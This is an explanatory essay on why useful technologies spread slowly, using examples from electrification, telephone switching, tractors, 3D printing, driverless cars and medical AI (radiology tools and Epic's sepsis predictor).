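Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology. David and Wright cite a definition of such a technology as one that has wide scope for improvement, applies across many uses, goes into many products and processes, and strongly complements other technologies. Two things are complementary when each makes the other more valuable. A motor on every machine was worth more in a factory laid out for it, and that layout was impractical without the motors. Complementary investment is the spending on everything else a technology needs before it pays off.

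A useful technology can depend on many other changes before it spreads. David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, lists new buildings and equipment, workers' skills, forms of organisation, property law, regulation and habits of mind, and argues that putting them in place typically takes decades. Some of that effort goes into dead ends. But the label "general-purpose" predicts little by itself. Scholars have applied it to technologies ranging from the waterwheel to lasers, and David and Wright worry that history may not have been long enough for so many separate revolutions.

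Complementary investment can also distort productivity figures, a pattern that the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named the productivity J-curve in 2021. Much of what a firm spends on a new technology goes into intangible assets, such as redesigned processes and trained staff, which the accounts mostly don't record as investment. The firm therefore looks less productive than it is while it builds these assets, and more productive than it is once they start to raise output.

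Suppose a firm with 100 workers sells $10 million of goods a year. It buys an AI system, whose price this example ignores for simplicity, and ten workers spend a year redesigning the firm's procedures instead of making goods. Sales fall to $9 million that year. The new procedures are worth the $1 million of output the firm gave up, but they don't appear in its accounts. From the following year, the ten workers are back at their usual jobs, and the procedures add $200,000 a year to sales.

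| Period | Sales | Measured productivity | Productivity with the new procedures counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | $10.0 million | 100 | 100 |
| Year of redesign | $9.0 million | 90 | 100 |
| Each later year | $10.2 million | 102 | 100 |

In the last column, the new procedures count as $1 million of output in the year of redesign and as $200,000 of input in each later year. The true figure stays the same throughout, so the dip and the rise both come from not counting the procedures as an asset. If the technology also made the firm better at using its resources, the last row would be higher in both columns. Across an economy, measured productivity is too low while firms build more of these assets than they draw on, and too high later.

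The J-curve can become an excuse for a bad investment. If the firm's redesign had been a failure, its measured productivity would still have fallen to 90 in the first year. One would expect an early dip from either a good or a bad investment, and can distinguish them only by their results in later years.

Evidence that the complements matter is firmer than evidence from any dip. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, cite work by Brynjolfsson, Wang Jin and Kristina McElheran on predictive analytics, software that forecasts from a firm's data. The software's effect on a firm's performance depended on the firm's existing investment in information technology, the education of its workers and its production strategy.

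### One task tied to many others

Feigenbaum and Gross study telephone operators at AT&T, the dominant American telephone company. Operators connected calls by hand, and by the 1920s they made up more than half of the company's workforce, the largest in the country. Mechanical switching dates from 1889, but AT&T did not install its first dial telephones until November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. It replaced its last local operators, on Santa Catalina Island off California, in June 1978.

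AT&T was slow to automate call switching even though it had plenty of capital, knew the technology well and made its own equipment, so the usual explanations for delay don't apply. It was slow because it had built its business around human operators. Switching calls by hand had shaped its services, prices, billing and dealings with customers, so a machine that only connected calls would not have worked with much of the rest of the business. Feigenbaum and Gross call this an integral task, meaning one that complements many other activities in the firm. An integral task can hold up automation even if the machine never makes a mistake. In O-ring models of production, by contrast, the problem is that one faulty step spoils the whole product.

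City records and census data from 1910 to 1940 show that the number of operators fell sharply after AT&T switched. But AT&T also hired more electrical engineers, mechanics, service inspectors and managers, and each manager supervised fewer people.

Reorganisation explains why automation started late better than it explains why it then took sixty years to spread. Feigenbaum and Gross point to the size of local markets to explain the slow spread. A telephone exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Manual switching became unmanageable in large cities, but operators in small towns could cope, so a machine would have saved little there. Automation spread as the equipment improved and towns grew, much as the reaper did in David's threshold model.

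One company's history can't establish how common integral tasks are, and AT&T was a regulated monopoly with no competitor pushing it to move faster. Feigenbaum and Gross answer that the way regulators set AT&T's rates rewarded spending on equipment, and that fixed margins gave the company a reason to control costs. They also give examples of technologies that spread fast because little else had to change. Vaccines and antibiotics did not require doctors to practise differently, and fraud-detection software can fit into a bank's existing payment process.

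They also class hybrid corn as easy to adopt, but David disagrees. He argues that to get the full benefit, farmers had to buy fertiliser and tanks to hold it, find more water and control the extra weeds. They also needed credit to buy the next year's seed if a harvest failed. If he is right, even the textbook example of a simple replacement required a good deal of complementary investment, which some farms could afford more easily than others.

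### The case of the tractor

Manuelli and Seshadri challenge the idea that slow adoption requires such obstacles. American farms had more than 26 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 3 million in 1960. Tractors cost about as much in the 1920s as in the 1940s and 1950s, yet farmers adopted them much faster in the later period. Economists had generally concluded that farmers adopted tractors too slowly. By one estimate, for every Corn Belt farmer who owned a tractor in 1929, another should have bought one but had not.

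In Manuelli and Seshadri's model, farmers are free to adopt tractors as soon as they are profitable. They can rent any machine, animal or piece of land, they know what each is worth, and they choose the most profitable mix every year. Given actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the model closely matches the spread of the tractor, including the S-shape, though its horses disappear faster after 1940 than they actually did.

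In the model, two changes explain most of the tractor's slow spread: better tractors and higher farm wages. An index of tractor quality more than doubled between 1920 and 1955, so the cost of pulling a plough fell sharply even though tractor prices held steady. Farm wages stagnated until about 1930, halved by 1934, and then doubled between 1940 and 1950. Horses need more labour than tractors do, so they stayed competitive until wages rose. The model produces about 30% too few tractors in the late 1950s if wages are held at their 1910 level, and falls much further short if quality is held at its 1910 level instead.

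The model's impressive fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Manuelli and Seshadri chose some of its parameters to match the numbers of tractors and horses in 1910 and 1960, and they adjusted farm productivity so that total output would match throughout. The real test is how well the model matches the numbers of tractors and horses between those years. They also averaged prices over five years, which they concede partly stands in for the adjustment costs that the model leaves out. Even if farmers did face obstacles to adopting tractors, a model without those obstacles can fit the data.

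The model also takes the improvement in tractors as given, but that improvement was itself slow. Gross finds in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology* that early tractors spread quickly for the few jobs they could do, and that their use stayed limited until designers made them more versatile. For farmers whose crops the early machines couldn't handle, the delay came from the machine's design. A count of tractors per farm doesn't distinguish that delay from reluctance to buy.

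### Telling the explanations apart

The tractor result suggests that wages may also help explain the spread of the electric factory. Wages rose steeply in the 1920s, just as manufacturers were rebuilding their plants, and higher wages would have made labour-saving factories more attractive even if reorganising had cost nothing. The timing is consistent with both rising wages and the cost of reorganising as explanations.

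The most direct test is to look for firms that would already profit from a technology but don't use it. This requires data on each firm's wages and running costs, and a measure of the technology's quality in the year studied. Quality is easy to mismeasure. When Manuelli and Seshadri treated a 1910 tractor as equal to a 1960 one, farmers appeared to have been slow to adopt tractors.

Comparing new and old plants under the same prices would also help show whether reorganisation is the obstacle. If so, new plants should adopt first, because they have no old layout to undo. If firms can instead rent everything they need, the age of the plant should make no difference. The comparison needs care because people who open new plants may also be more willing to take risks.

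Sudden changes in wages or prices offer another test. If firms are only waiting for adoption to become profitable, they should adopt soon after wages jump. If they have to reorganise, spending on training and redesign should rise first, and adoption should follow some years later. Staff records like AT&T's are useful here because they show whether a firm changed only the task it automated or much else as well.

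Part of the disagreement is about what to count as a cost. A threshold model predicts that a firm will put off a purchase if reorganising would cost more than the firm would gain, provided the model includes the cost of reorganising. In practice, though, it matters which cost is larger. If a tool costs $50,000 a year and the changes around it cost $500,000, halving the price of the tool will attract few new buyers.

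## Why did 3D printing not replace factories?

3D printing did not replace factories, although some forecasters expected it to when the price of a basic printer fell below $250 in the early 2010s. For most products, moulding or casting still cost less. Where printing did have an advantage, manufacturers often needed years to redesign the part and prove that a printer could make it the same way every time.

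### Building an object in layers

3D printing starts with a computer model of an object. Software cuts the model into a stack of cross-sections, and the printer forms them one on top of another (Quinlan and Hart, *Additive Manufacturing*, 2020). In laser sintering, a common industrial method, the machine spreads a thin layer of powder, and a laser fuses the powder inside the outline of the lowest cross-section. The machine then spreads fresh powder on top for the next one. Other printers squeeze out melted plastic or harden a liquid with light. Engineers call all these methods additive manufacturing.

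Factories usually cut a part from a solid block or force molten material into a mould. Both methods limit a part's shape, because a cutting tool has to reach every surface and molten material has to flow into every corner. A 3D printer can build closed channels inside a solid part. It also needs no mould, so a manufacturer can change the design by editing a file.

Chuck Hull introduced the first 3D printing process, stereolithography, in 1986 through 3D Systems. For decades engineers used printers mainly to make prototypes, which only have to show what a part will look like or how it will fit. Several key patents expired from the mid-2000s onwards, new firms entered the market, and hobbyists began to buy desktop machines.

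### The forecasts and what followed

Enthusiasm for 3D printing peaked between about 2012 and 2014. In February 2013 the American president told Congress that it would "revolutionize the way we make almost everything". The Washington Post's *Let's curb our 3D-printer enthusiasm, folks* expressed concern about that claim. That September the investment adviser Motley Fool predicted that 3D printing would close 112,000 Chinese factories, according to strategy+business' *A Skeptic's Guide to 3D Printing*. Hobbyists imagined printers becoming as common as microwave ovens, and the manufacturer MakerBot named one of its models the Replicator, after the machine in *Star Trek* that produces any object on demand.

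In 2015 the business scholar Richard D'Aveni expected that within five years, fast, fully automated printers would make even standard parts economically in large quantities. Five years later, Quinlan and Hart found that printing was still generally economical only for products whose makers could afford the extra cost, such as aircraft components and medical implants.

Market forecasts are easier to check. The research firm Context expected sales of printers, materials and services to grow from just under $4 billion in 2014 to $15.8 billion in five years, which required growth of about 32% a year. TechRadar's *Is 3D printing just a fad* reported this forecast in a year when printer companies' share prices were falling. Wohlers Associates' *New Wohlers Report 2026 Values Additive Manufacturing Market at $24.2B* puts growth before the pandemic at above 20% a year. At 20%, the market would have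 reached only about $10 billion by 2019.

How many years early the forecast was depends on whose market estimate is used. AM Research puts the market at $16 billion in 2025 (*3D Printing Market Hits $16B in 2025 as Growth Picks Up Again*), which would make Context's forecast about six years too early. Wohlers Associates puts it at $24.2 billion for the same year, up 10.9%. Its estimate for 2024 was $21.9 billion, after growth of 9.1%, so on its figures the industry passed $15.8 billion by 2023 at the latest. AM Research now forecasts $57 billion by 2034, which would require growth of about 15% a year, compared with the 10% it most recently measured.

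The 3D printing industry grew severalfold in a decade but still fell far short of replacing factories. CSIS's *Achieving an Additive Manufacturing Breakthrough* estimated that a breakthrough would mean growing at least tenfold, to hundreds of billions of dollars. Recent growth has come more from people using printers than from buying new ones. In 2025, revenue from printing services rose 15.5%, while revenue from selling and servicing printing systems rose 3.6%.

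### The break-even volume

Moulding is expensive to start and cheap to continue, because somebody has to make the mould before the first part. Printing needs no mould, but each part costs more. If a mould costs T, each moulded part costs m and each printed part costs p, then printing is cheaper for any number of parts N that satisfies

N < T / (p − m)

Suppose a mould costs $20,000, each moulded part costs another $1, and each printed part costs $21. Printing costs $20 more per part, so the two methods break even at 1,000 parts. A firm that needs 100 parts would pay $2,100 to print them and $20,100 to mould them. For 100,000 parts, printing would cost $2.1 million and moulding $120,000. To match moulding at that volume, a printed part would have to cost $1.20, or 94% less.

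The mould figures are invented, but $21 is close to an estimate from real machines. *On the Economics of Additive Manufacturing* describes experiments at the University of Nottingham in which an expert and a novice each ran the same series of 14 builds of a plastic test part. The researchers recorded labour, powder and energy for builds of up to five parts, then used a cost model to extend the results to a full machine, which holds 55. Excluding failures, the novice's cost fell from $333 for a single part to $70 each for five and $33 each for 55. The expert, who used much less fresh powder, reached $21 each for 55. The cost stops falling there because the 56th part needs a new build with its own set-up, whereas a moulded part keeps getting cheaper as the volume grows.

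Failures made large builds even less attractive. Of the 32 builds the two operators started, four failed outright and destroyed everything in the machine. The researchers used these failures to estimate a failure rate of 0.016% per layer. A build that uses the machine's full height has 3,300 layers, so only about 59% of such builds would finish (0.99984^3300). With all types of failure included, the novice's cost with a full machine rose to $56 a part, and the cheapest choice was to stop at 25 parts. Four failures are too few to estimate the rate precisely, but the expert had as many as the novice, which suggests that the failures came more from the process than from the operator.

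Whether printing could get cheap enough depended on how quickly the industry moved down its experience curve. Costs on this curve tend to fall by a fixed percentage each time total past production doubles. Two business professors compared microchips with gas cookers in their strategy+business article. The cost of a transistor fell 43% with each doubling, and production doubled every 1.2 years. The cost of a gas cooker fell 32% with each doubling, but production took twenty years to double. At those rates, a 94% cut takes about six years for transistors and well over a century for cookers. The professors expected printers to behave more like cookers, since most of a printer consists of motors, casings and other parts that were already about as cheap as they were likely to get.

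Printing has since become cheaper than casting for some parts. In 2021 GE Aviation, the jet-engine maker, switched four turbine parts from casting to printing and expected to save up to 35%, according to The Fabricator's *Engine-maker changes from casting to additively manufacturing turbine parts* (2021). Eric Gatlin, who led the company's work on printing, told MfgNewsWeb that it was the first time a printed replacement had cost less than the cast version. By then GE had been mass-producing printed parts for six years.

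### Hearing aids

The hearing-aid industry did switch to 3D printing almost completely, in less than 500 days. The shell of a custom hearing aid has to fit one person's ear, so manufacturers could never spread the cost of a mould over thousands of identical copies. Shells are also small and light. Printing cut production from nine steps to three: scanning, modelling and printing.

The groundwork for 3D-printed hearing aids took much longer, and *Is 3D Printing a Threat to Global Trade* (Freund, Mulabdic and Ruta, 2019) traces it from failed attempts in the late 1980s and early 1990s. In 2001 two Danish students built a scanner that could turn the shape of a hearing aid's shell into a digital file. A German firm introduced a printable material that was safe to wear in 2002. In 2005 the manufacturer Phonak bought a new kind of printer and, after some trial and error, made shells that matched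 the colour and feel of ordinary ones. Six companies controlled about 99% of the world market, so a few decisions could change the whole industry. Technicians still fitted the electronics, and their skills remained useful.

Many people expected 3D printing to move production close to customers and so reduce trade. Analysts at the bank ING thought it might eliminate up to 40% of world trade by 2040. Freund and colleagues tested this idea on hearing aids, using export data from 1995 to 2016. Printing took over hearing aid production in 2007. They compared exports of hearing aids before and after that year with exports of other high-tech instruments in the same customs category, controlling for lasting differences in what each country exports and for anything that affected all of a country's exports in a given year. Hearing aid exports rose 58% more than exports of the comparison products.

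For 33 countries, they also compared hearing-aid exports with the mix of each country's other exports that had best tracked them before the switch. The gap was similar, at 56% by 2016, though chance alone would produce one that large about 12% of the time. The published version found that exports doubled or nearly doubled after five years, according to UC San Diego's *Despite Fears, 3D Printing Has Positive Effects on Global Trade*. All these estimates depend on a single product. The industry also went through a wave of mergers at about the same time, and the method would count any effect of the mergers as an effect of printing.

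Trade in hearing aids probably grew because printing made them better and cheaper to produce, so people bought more of them. The price of hearing aids imported into the United States fell by about a quarter after 2007. Denmark, Switzerland and Singapore, where the early innovators were, remained the main exporters because printing in volume still took expensive equipment and specialised staff. So even in the industry where 3D printing succeeded most completely, the printers were installed in factories. This pattern may not hold for bulky goods. When Freund and colleagues looked at 35 other products, the gain in trade shrank as products got heavier and could even turn into a loss.

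### The fuel nozzle

GE printed the fuel nozzle tip for the LEAP, a new jet engine, because it could not make the part any other way. The walnut-sized tip had 14 internal passages, and GE's engineers tried to cast it eight times and failed each time, according to *Transformation In 3D* (Kover, 2018), an article on GE's own website. The printed tip replaced 20 welded pieces with one, weighed 25% less and lasted five times as long. GE also calls it 30% more cost-efficient. *On the Economics of Additive Manufacturing*, which counts 18 pieces, attributes the choice to the lower weight and to cooling channels that stop fuel residue building up, not to cheaper manufacturing.

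GE Aviation had previously printed only prototypes. Its engineers had to modify off-the-shelf printers, win certification from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and work out how to make the nozzle in quantity. About 100 people worked on the production process. The company planned to invest $50 million in a plant in Auburn, Alabama, which began producing nozzles in 2015. It had to calibrate every printer it added.

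GE's own forecast was far better than forecasts for the whole industry. GE expected to make 12,000 nozzles in 2017 and about 100,000 in total by the end of the decade. It delivered 8,000 in 2017 and announced the 100,000th in August 2021, according to GE Aerospace (2021). It knew what it would print and had orders for the engines. But the volumes are small by the standards of mass production. The 1,118 LEAP engines built in 2018 had 19 nozzles each, or about 21,000 in all.

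### Making the same part twice

GE engineer Peter Martinello said that printing offers real freedom if you need one part, but that printing thousands of consistent copies is harder than anything the company had done before. *The Devil Is In The Details* (Kellner, 2018) follows his team as it prepared to print a bracket that holds an engine cover open. Smoke from the melting metal could scatter the laser beam and leave soot in the part, so the team strengthened the machine's ventilation. It spent several months getting the printers to make identical brackets. Then it locked every setting, because the small adjustments that engineers make freely during development are not acceptable in production.

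Two printers of the same model can produce slightly different parts, and so can one printer at different times. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Statistical and Data-Driven Methods for Additive Manufacturing Qualification* (2024), Mark Benedict of the US Air Force Research Laboratory said that some builds last months, long enough for the lasers to drift out of calibration. Recalibrating them can take days. In its *Recommended Guidance for Certification of AM Components* (2025), AIA, a trade group that includes the manufacturers, still calls repeatability from part to part a significant challenge.

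For this reason a manufacturer has to qualify the process as well as the part. Under AIA's guidance, it sets limits for the powder, tests each machine, finds out which settings affect the metal's strength, and keeps them constant. If it changes one, it has to qualify the process again. It also tests the material in stages, from small samples through whole parts to the complete aircraft. The rules are no stricter for printed parts than for others, but manufacturers have more than 70 years of data on machining and still have to collect their data on printing. GE's team shortened the work by printing its bracket in a cobalt-chrome alloy that the FAA had already certified for use in engines, instead of the nickel alloy used in the original bracket.

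Benedict told the workshop that qualification is so inefficient that it cancels many of the benefits of printing. The Air Force took seven years to become willing to test one type of printed plastic on a crewed flight. It has had more success with a spacecraft thruster that only has to run for ten hours, because engineers can test it for its whole working life, which they can't do with an airframe that has to last for decades.

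3D printing fell furthest short of expectations on flexibility. In *Getting Past the Hype About 3-D Printing*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article drawing on 80 interviews, Bonnín Roca, Vaishnav and colleagues point out that a good printer can in theory make a wide range of designs, but safety rules may dictate how its owner sets it up. They also expected economies of scale to keep most production away from customers, and thought a rapid move to customised goods was unlikely. For aviation, *When risks cannot be seen* (2017), by Bonnín Roca and colleagues, proposed that regulators revise their standards periodically and treat companies differently according to their technical ability. This would let rules loosen as knowledge grows, though it could also favour large firms that already have the expertise.

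Parts also need a lot of work after printing. Workers have to remove loose powder, cut the part off its base plate and take away temporary supports. A metal part may then need heat treatment to relieve stress, high pressure to close internal holes, machining, and a scan to look for defects. Gatlin told Kellner that no part goes straight from the printer into an engine.

Skilled people were scarce too, and Quinlan and Hart name workforce skills as one of the main limits on adoption. The largest gains from printing come from shapes that cannot be cast, so printing a part designed for casting gives up much of the advantage. GE's engineers used printing to replace 855 components of a small aircraft engine with about a dozen, which meant redesigning much of the engine. GE also set up a team of almost 200 consultants to help its customers use the technology, which suggests that customers needed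 expertise as well as printers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

3D printing was held back by a cost per part that barely falls with volume, since the hundred-thousandth part takes as much powder and machine time as the hundredth. AI has an advantage here because training a model, like making a mould, is a large cost that the supplier pays once and can spread over millions of users, and copying software costs almost nothing. AI does have running costs, however, and if a person has to check each answer, that cost recurs with every use, as inspection does for printed parts.

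AI models are also more general than 3D printers. A printer for metal can't print plastic, while one language model can draft a letter, translate it and write the code to send it. People needed little skill or equipment to try a language model, and most American adults now use them. Home printing never became that popular. *Where is 3D Printing in Gartner's Hype Cycle*, an article from the industry's own press, says that very few people have a printer and that few of those use it every day. The disappointment over home printing is therefore weak evidence about consumer demand for AI.

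Process qualification has a much closer counterpart in AI. A firm that tests an AI system on insurance claims has tested one model, with one set of instructions and one scaffold, on one kind of document. If the supplier replaces the model, the test results may no longer apply, even if the new model is better on average. Here the firm is worse off than GE, which decides for itself when to change a printer's settings. Qualification can also take away a model's generality, as it took away a printer's flexibility. For example, a hospital may have approval to use a model for only one medical question, even if the model can answer almost any.

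Benedict expected printing to become worthwhile soonest where it replaces a poor or inconsistent method. The same is probably true of AI, because a system that makes mistakes can still improve on a process that makes more of them. Judging by hearing aids, another promising use is work in which every item is different anyway and the inputs are already digital or could easily become so. These are guesses from a few famous successes, and printing may have failed for equally promising products that nobody wrote case studies about.

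Redesign matters for both technologies, but it should be quicker with AI. GE made its existing bracket 10% lighter by printing it with small changes. The nozzle, which engineers designed without regard to what a foundry could cast, became 25% lighter and needed no welding. A firm that uses AI to speed up one step of an old procedure also gets the smaller gain. Unlike GE, it can try a different procedure on a few dozen cases and drop it a week later, as long as mistakes in those cases cost little to fix.

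## What held back driverless cars and AI that reads medical scans?

Firms can experiment freely with AI where mistakes are easy to fix, but on a road or in a hospital a mistake can kill someone. In both places, demonstrations came long before routine use. A computer steered a car across America 25 years before the public could hail one with no driver. In the 2010s, software matched doctors at spotting some diseases on scans, yet radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, have remained in short supply.

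### From a drive across America to a taxi service

In 1995 two researchers from Carnegie Mellon University rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in a minivan whose computer did 98% of the steering while they worked the accelerator and brake. In 2004 DARPA, the American military's research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and none got further than about seven miles. A year later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile course.

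Google started its own driverless car project in 2009. In 2012 its co-founder Sergey Brin predicted that ordinary people could use driverless cars within five years. The project later became Waymo, which won permission in 2018 to test cars without a driver on California's public roads (Billington, *Waymo given permit for public testing of fully driverless vehicles in California*, 2018). Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2023, and began limited service in Austin in 2024. These dates come from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a summary by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety of its own research, which American insurers fund.

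Waymo's weekly rides then grew quickly, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025 (eWeek, *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*) and more than half a million by November 2026 (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The company still runs driverless rides in only 15 metropolitan areas.

### Why the last problems take longest

A short drive is weak evidence of safety. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 miles would complete about 99 out of 100 ten-mile demonstrations without making one. Human drivers do far better. Waymo estimates that in the cities where it operates, they are involved in an injury crash about once every 265,000 miles.

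Progress slows because engineers solve the common problems first. Suppose one common situation makes a car fail once every 1,000 miles, and 1,000 rare situations each make it fail once every 10 million miles. Solving the common problem removes about 91% of all failures. The car now fails once every 10,000 miles, and solving any one of the rare problems removes only 0.1% of the remaining failures. Engineers may not know about most of the rare problems, because a test fleet that drives 100,000 miles a month would meet each one about once every eight years.

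Developers can use simulation to give driverless cars more practice, but only in situations that someone has recorded or imagined. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor compare driverless cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself. AlphaZero needed only a few hours because losing a game does no harm. Cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in more realistic conditions, which produced better data and then better software. This took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round could expand on the one before.

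Waymo followed this pattern, starting with staff behind the wheel, then running cars with empty driver's seats in Phoenix, and later expanding to denser cities and freeways. Its cars now drive millions of miles a week, so they may encounter a once-in-10-million-mile situation at least several times a year. But a company can only run a fleet that large if its cars are already fairly safe.

People also help when the software can't interpret a situation. A Waymo car can contact a remote worker for advice, which Waymo says is partly why it has been able to expand safely. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the service is "highly automated" rather than autonomous. These workers are a complementary investment that passengers never see, and a count of driverless rides doesn't measure how much of their time each ride takes.

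### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was Waymo's main rival in San Francisco. In August 2023 California allowed both companies to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact. The car steered towards the kerb, as is sensible after many collisions, and dragged her about 20 feet.

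California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. It said that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by not at first showing officials the video of the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. The case suggests that a company's dealings with its regulator can matter as much as its software. Because the DMV cited both safety and misrepresentation, the case doesn't establish that one crash is enough to end a service.

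Few companies have got as far as Cruise did. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, 36 companies have permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six have received permits to test without one.

### How much safer are Waymo's cars?

Through June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports that they had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

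Waymo counts the crashes involving its own cars that federal rules require it to report, whoever was at fault. It calculates the human crash rate from police records and official estimates of miles driven in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. Waymo then raises the human rate because roughly 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crash rates differ within a city. The result is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for Waymo, or about 1,023 crashes against 182 over the whole distance.

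Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. The human average includes drunk drivers, tired drivers and people in old cars, so the comparison shows how Waymo does against current traffic, not against a careful driver in a new car. Waymo partly addresses this with insurance data. Over 25 million miles, it had 90% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

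The comparison also doesn't adjust for time of day, and the cities in it get little snow. Waymo has not driven enough miles to show whether its cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes. Reimer adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so many of the miles were driven by earlier versions of the system.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study of older data, reached a similar conclusion. It compared driverless cars with human drivers, using crash reports from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, then judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers in the same places.

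Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Overall, they had 81% fewer injury crashes, very close to the company's own figure. Both estimates depend on mileage that Waymo supplies voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

### The freeway ban

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, and its cars had problems on freeways in 2026. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025 but paused them in May 2026 after cars entered construction zones. In June it filed a recall report describing more than a dozen such incidents. In some of them, cars had driven past signs saying a ramp was closed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo gradually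 resumed freeway rides from late July.

On November 5, three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. A day later, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways on November 11, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo says nobody was hurt and no cars collided, but it paused driverless freeway rides everywhere. It can't resume them in California until it convinces the DMV that its cars reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles.

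Waymo then issued two recalls on November 20, one concerning closed freeway lanes and the other cars that did not stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. The recalls covered all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Ten days later, one of the faults still had no fix.

The low crash rate is compatible with the ban because it is an average over every mile, and closed lanes make up very few of those miles. Even a serious weakness there would hardly change it. Because the cars run the same software, thousands of them may also misread the same arrangement of cones, whereas a human driver's mistake is limited to one car. Road workers are exposed to that risk however well the cars drive elsewhere.

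Reimer thinks the public will expect these services to be "magnitudes safer" than human drivers as they expand, and that being somewhat better won't be enough. If so, the standard for deployment can't be set from crash statistics alone, because it also depends on what people will tolerate from a machine.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that AI would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

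Nine years later, demand for radiologists was higher than ever. In *The algorithm will see you now*, Mousa (2025) reports that American training programmes in diagnostic radiology offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over the same period, so the real increase was closer to 10%, but even that would be surprising if machines were replacing radiologists. In *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, Lohr (2025) reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016 and used more than 250 AI models across its departments.

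Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, when he had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His forecast combined a claim about what software could do with a claim about how many doctors hospitals would need, and the second would not have followed even if the first had been correct.

Most of the tools were too narrow to replace a radiologist. By 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 AI products for radiology. A typical product detects one or a few conditions on one type of scan. Mousa found that about 60% dealt with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, conditions that account for a much smaller share of hospital scans. A radiologist who checks a chest scan for a blood clot also has to notice a broken rib or an unexpected tumour. Models that cover many conditions at once would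 reduce this problem, but they would still have to work on scans from hospitals that were not in their training data.

Models that read medical scans often perform worse at hospitals they weren't trained on. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech and colleagues, 2018) tested models on about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. In three of five comparisons, the models did significantly worse on X-rays from a new system. A model could also identify which of two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from one of these systems and about 1% of those from the other. A model trained on both could therefore score well by recognising the hospital, without learning much about the signs of pneumonia, and this shortcut would not work at a third hospital.

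Reading scans is also only part of a radiologist's job. In a 2012 study at three Vancouver hospitals, radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised examinations, advised other doctors, taught and performed procedures. If AI halved their interpretation time, it would free about 18% of their working day, and more scans could soon fill that time.

### The sepsis alarm that followed the doctors

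Epic's sepsis predictor had the same trouble outside the laboratory, and hospitals discovered this only after widely adopting it. A reliable early warning would be valuable because every hour of delay in treating sepsis can matter.

In Epic's internal tests, the tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reported a score of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

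Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert level the hospital used, the tool flagged 843 of them and missed the other 1,709. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to investigate about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already recognised many of the cases it flagged. It caught only 183 patients who had not received antibiotics promptly, or 7% of everyone with sepsis.

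One cause was that the tool used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, though doctors often place those orders because they already suspect it. Statisticians call this leakage, meaning that the model's input data contains information about the answer it is supposed to predict.

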